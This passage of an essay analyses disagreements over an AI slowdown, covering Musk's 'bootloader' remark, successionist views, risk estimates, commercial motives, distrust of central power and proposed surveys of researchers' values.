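Ginevra Davis, who wrote the Arena essay, described the 2025 post as the work of someone who "gave up" after more than a decade of trying to save the human future he wanted. She also saw some awe in it, and compared bootloaders to immigrants who left their homes so that others could have a better life. The October post, published seven months after she wrote, fits her description fairly well. People who can't prevent something often look for a way to be proud of it. The comparison with immigrants is imperfect, because their children are usually glad to have them around, and nobody knows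 whether a superintelligence would be glad to have humans around.

Truthdig's article, also from before the post, is less flattering to Musk. It argues that he was never a humanist in the ordinary sense, because he wants to merge people with machines. In its account, he and Page agreed that humans were a temporary stage and differed only over what should come next. If so, Musk's values didn't change in October 2026; he only became franker about them. This understates their difference, since someone who wants to make the transition himself has a reason to care what happens to people during it.

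Musk's wording allows several of these readings. A computer doesn't usually delete its bootloader once the main system is running, so the metaphor implies that humans lose control, but not necessarily that they die. He was also replying to a fan's remark about his use of the abbreviation "SI" in 2014, an unlikely place to announce support for human extinction. Still, he chose the word "great" and didn't mention people going to the stars too. It is reasonable to conclude that he now sees something good in AI spreading beyond Earth, but one sentence is too little evidence that he wants everyone to die.

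Musk also has a commercial reason to like the image. His rocket company now includes his AI business and plans to run AI computing in orbit, so it hopes to make money by sending machine intelligence into space.

Musk's support for a slowdown is compatible with any of these readings. A humanist would want time to make sure people stayed in charge. A successionist who thought a rushed AI would be worth 0.1 and a careful one 0.9 would also want time, and so might a businessman whose models were behind. No one could have worked out Musk's values from his policies alone, or predicted from his values in August whether he would back Amodei in September.

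### Risk, power and money

Most of these disagreements seem to be more about risk than about who deserves the future. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Andreessen considers the fear a category error. For someone with almost any ordinary concern for human life, the gap between those two views is enough to change which policy to support. The size of the risk is not quite the same as D, however. Someone could think AI is very dangerous and still oppose a slowdown because nobody could enforce it, or because researchers would waste the extra time.

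People's motives can also affect how dangerous they think AI is. People who want to build AI quickly have a reason to believe that it is safe, and those who would be happy with a machine successor may not look very hard for dangers to humans. Values could then influence policy indirectly, by affecting which estimates of risk people believe. Verdon's confidence that markets will tame AI might be an example, but Andreessen is also confident of this and doesn't share Verdon's values.

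Distrust of central power best explains the open-weights column of the table. Verdon, Andreessen and Buterin all fear a monopoly on AI and want powerful models to be widely available. According to Chartable's summary of his debate with the safety advocate Connor Leahy, Verdon warned of over-legislation and centralised control. An interview with Buterin by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that works on AI risk, lists trust in authority as "the big under-the-radar driver of disagreements about AI".

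That seems right, but distrust doesn't settle every question. Buterin distrusts governments but would still accept his pause button in an emergency, because he thinks the danger from AI could become greater than the danger from the bodies that control the button. In the model, a fear of tyranny makes delay less valuable, since a pause that cuts the risk of takeover by five percentage points is hardly worthwhile if it adds four points of risk that somebody uses it to seize permanent power.

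In September, critics first pointed to commercial interest as the explanation. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter the same day, he wrote that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Trent thought the word "frontier" protected the companies already at the frontier.

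Karpf's point about the share sale is a fair test of sincerity, because people who mean what they say will usually sacrifice something for it. It isn't decisive, because Amodei could think that a company with more money would have more influence over the rules, or that giving up the sale would only help less careful rivals. Karpf has a better argument about enforcement, which matters whatever anyone's motives are. Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power because the government can punish banks that ignore them.

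The commercial explanation fits almost any position a company takes. If the leading company wants a slowdown, critics can say it is protecting its lead. If a company that has fallen behind wants one, as OpenAI did by Karpf's account of the race, they can say it needs time to catch up. If either had opposed a slowdown, they could have called it greedy for sales. The explanation works better for firms whose income depends directly on speed. Nvidia sells chips that would be needed less urgently in a slowdown, and Andreessen's firm, a16z, has published an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". Even there, a commercial interest doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and Andreessen believed in markets long before he had any AI companies to protect.

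### What surveys could settle

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed AI researchers off the record, provides the most direct evidence that the split over survival obstructs policy. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Qureshi about a man at a conference who worried less about what would happen to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys", meaning people, "are still running the show". Another influential figure told her he was far more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year.

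Sun calls such views "successionist-lite". She doesn't think most people in the AI laboratories share them, but she thinks they make it very hard to advance safety policy when people can't agree that humans should stay in control. People with these views would surely be difficult partners in writing a law on human control. But Sun doesn't identify a law that failed because of them, and none of the public arguments made in September against slowing down rested on a preference for machines.

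A survey could measure how often people who hold these views also oppose a slowdown, but nobody seems to have published one covering both topics among AI researchers or accelerationists. The survey of American adults on sentient AI comes closest, but it measured moral concern for AI, not willingness to let AI replace people.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Respondents therefore disagreed about speed even when asked specifically about humanity's future. Some may have counted machines as part of that future, as Bostrom's definition would allow, but it is hard to believe that enough did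 to explain the disagreement.

A better survey would ask about each term of the model separately: how good a future of flourishing, conscious machines would be if no humans were left, how much a five-year slowdown would lower the chance of a takeover, what would be lost by waiting, and whether the respondent would support the slowdown. If values matter in the way the model implies, answers to the question about machines should predict support for a slowdown among people who think it would work, but hardly at all among people who think it wouldn't.
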